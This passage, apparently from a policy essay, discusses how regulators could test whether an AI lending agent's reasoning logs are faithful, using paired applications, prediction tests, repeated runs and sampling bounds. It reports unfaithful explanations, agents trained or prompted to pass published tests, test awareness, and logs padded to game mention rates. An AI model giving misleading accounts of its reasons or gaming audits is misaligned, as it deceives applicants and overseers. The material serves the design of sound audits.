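New York City's Local Law 144 already requires an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools every year (Barach, 2026, *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*). Those audits report how often each group gets selected, so they don't test whether a tool's stated reasons are true. The supervisory texts that Ren and colleagues reviewed don't include such a test either, so a regulator would have to adapt methods from research.

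### Predicting the next decision

If the log records the real reason for a refusal, it should help a reader predict what the agent will do when the facts change. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) defined a test of this, called counterfactual simulatability. The examiner shows one group of readers an application, the refusal and the log, and shows a second group only the application and the refusal. Both groups then predict the agent's decision on a changed version of the application.

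Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, score the result as the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

Suppose readers without the log predict 350 of 500 decisions correctly (70%) and readers with it predict 395 (79%). The log adds 9 points out of a possible 30, so the score is 30%.

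Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as patients who might have heart disease and employees who might leave their jobs. The scores ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanation helped more than an explanation by another model that had given the same answer, which suggests it contained information the other model lacked. This is some of the better evidence in favor of reasoning logs.

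But 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five readers, which were language models, to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. With the sexes swapped, it chose to swerve into the men. A reader who trusted the stated principle would have predicted that it would let the car continue again.

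A log can also improve predictions because the reader learns about lending from it, instead of about the agent. Line 6 states the policy limit, which would help anyone predict the decision of any competent loan officer. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) found a large effect of this kind. Seeing the reasoning that Llama-3-8B wrote before its answer improved predictions of its other answers by 24.0 percentage points, but the same text improved predictions of other models' answers by an average of 18.2. Explanations written after the answer added only about 3 to 4 points for the three models tested. In the loan test, the readers without the log should therefore still get section 4.2 and the debt calculation.

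The result also depends on who reads the log. In an earlier experiment, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) found that explanations helped both people and language models predict a model's behavior. A weaker reader model gained about twice as much as a stronger one, which had predicted better to begin with. A regulator comparing two lenders would have to use the same readers for both.

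A log may also be accurate but cover few situations. The loan log lets a reader predict what would happen at a ratio of 42%, but not what would happen if the applicant changed jobs. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* therefore separately measures how widely an explanation applies and how often its predictions come true. The examiner should choose the changed facts before reading the logs, and include some that don't appear in them.

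### Agents trained on the tests

Once a regulator publishes a test, developers can train agents to pass it. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) trained a model to pass the prediction test to try to make its reasoning more faithful. They added cues to questions, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and had a second model read the reasoning and predict what the first model would answer without the cue. When the reasoning misled the second model, the first model rewrote it to admit the cue's influence, and they trained the first model on the rewrites that led to correct predictions.

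The method worked well on cues. With gpt-oss-120b, a score that rewards detecting real influence and penalizes false alarms rose by 31 to 48 points on four sets of questions. On one set, training raised the share of cue-changed answers that the reader caught from 12% to 87%. In one example, the model had to judge someone who ate her husband's last donut, and the user had suggested that this was fine. The trained model first argued that eating it was wrong, then wrote that it would change its answer to match the user's view.

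The training improved predictions on ordinary changed questions by only about 2 points, and learning to admit cues didn't carry over to such questions. It also did little for cues that argued against an answer, raising Qwen3-235B's score from 53% to 57%, compared with 34% to 72% for cues in favour of one. The training also wasn't meant to stop models from following cues. A loan agent trained this way on names might disclose that a name counted against an applicant but still refuse the loan, and might not mention the effect of a postcode.

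A lender could also improve its test results without any training. Hase and Potts found that describing the test in the prompt helped, although training helped much more. A regulator should therefore read the agent's instructions and keep some of the tested traits and types of change secret.

Another way to game the test is to mention everything. If every log ended with a sentence giving the applicant's name as a reason, the mention rate would be a meaningless 100%. The examiner can detect this by checking the 2,260 pairs in which the decisions matched. If 12% of those pairs also had a log that gave the name as a reason, the 12.5% rate among the flipped pairs would be almost no evidence of when the name mattered.

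Models may also recognise a test. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models the same application side by side under four different names. When an open question afterwards asked what the request was for, the models described a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. They also ranked the four applicants equally every time, but they did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby, so the ties don't prove they were hiding a preference. When the researchers varied the quality of the applications to disguise the comparison, the models described it as a fairness test only 2% of the time. An examiner should therefore submit test applications one at a time, mixed with ordinary ones.

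Training an agent on a regulator's test can improve it, for example by teaching it to ignore names. But the agent may learn to behave well only on the traits the test covers, or its logs may improve while its decisions don't.

### From rates to one refused applicant

The result of 150 flips against 90 shows that names affect the agent's decisions in general, but it doesn't reveal whether a name affected this applicant's refusal. For a conventional scoring system, the answer takes two calculations. Barach's method computes

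Δ(x) = s(x) − s(x′),

where s(x) is the applicant's score and s(x′) is the score with protected traits set to those of the advantaged group. If the difference moves the applicant across the pass mark, the traits changed the decision. In a test on census data, reviewing the 5% of decisions that the method ranked highest uncovered 55% of the people harmed, compared with 6% when reviewers selected cases by group membership.

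This works because a scoring system returns the same score each time. The loan agent may not return the same decision, and *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that tests of faithfulness shouldn't treat a single run as definitive evidence. The examiner has to run each version of the application many times:

| Version of the application (invented figures) | Runs | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Original name, ratio 46% | 100 | 90 |
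| Different name, ratio 46% | 100 | 60 |
| Original name, ratio 42% | 100 | 4 |

Changing the name lowered the refusal rate by 30 points, far more than chance would explain. With only ten runs of each version, the same gap (nine refusals against six) would have been weak evidence, because chance produces a gap at least that large about 30% of the time.

The last row supports the log, because lowering the ratio below the limit nearly always led to approval. The stated reason did affect the decision, but the log was still unfaithful because it left out the name. A lender that tested only the ratio would have concluded that its log was sound.

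Even 300 runs can't show what caused the original refusal, because the agent also refused 60 times in 100 under the different name. The examiner can tell the applicant that the name raised the chance of refusal from about 60% to about 90%, but not whether a different name would have led to an approval that day.

The runs should use the settings the lender uses for real applications. Setting the temperature to zero reduces the noise, but Bellibatlu and colleagues warn that doing so tests a different system. If a name moves the chance of approval from 51% to 49%, an agent that always picks the more likely outcome will switch from approval to refusal every time, while the real agent will approve only slightly less often. Bellibatlu and colleagues also recommend running the versions in random order, so that a change in the provider's service during the day doesn't affect only one of them.

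### What no failures would prove

Suppose the examiner checks 300 refusals chosen at random and finds no log that misstates the policy limit. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If it is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly

p ≈ 3 / n,

which statisticians call the rule of three. For 300 cases, the examiner can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. A lender that refuses 100,000 applications a year could still issue up to 1,000 faulty logs. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, the examiner would need 3,000 cases without a failure.

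The bound applies to the whole group from which the examiner drew the sample. If only 15 of the 300 applications were close to the limit, the examiner could not rule out a failure rate of nearly 20% among borderline cases. An omitted factor is most likely to change the decision in those cases, so the examiner should sample more of them.

### Cost and access

The whole programme would take about 7,700 runs of the agent, including 5,000 for the paired applications. At an assumed 50 cents a run, that would cost about $3,850. Research budgets suggest that computing needn't be a serious obstacle. Khan and Bhuyan produced 36,690 scored records on free hardware. Arcuschin and colleagues cut the runs in their search for hidden biases by about a third by ending tests once the result was clear. An examiner who stops tests early has to set stricter thresholds for the early checks in advance, because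 repeatedly looking at unfinished results makes a false alarm more likely.

Skilled labour would cost more. Someone has to write 2,500 believable pairs of applications that differ only in the attribute being tested, then read the 480 logs from the flipped pairs. A language model could do the first reading, but the one that Arcuschin and colleagues used to find mentions agreed with human readers only 84% of the time, and it mostly erred by reporting mentions that weren't there. If the real mention rate is around one in eight, errors of that size could badly distort the measured rate, so people should check the model's results.

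The lender can supply its instructions, policy and search software, but it may not control the model. Bellibatlu and colleagues couldn't set or record the sampling settings for two of the hosted models they tested. For a third hosted model, run at temperature zero, results still differed between runs in 2.3% of comparisons. Over 400 requests, the service returned 48 different identifiers for that model's configuration. "Version 3.1" in line 1 of the loan log might also cover several configurations. A regulator could require the provider to keep one configuration fixed during the tests and to announce later changes, so that the lender knows when to repeat them.
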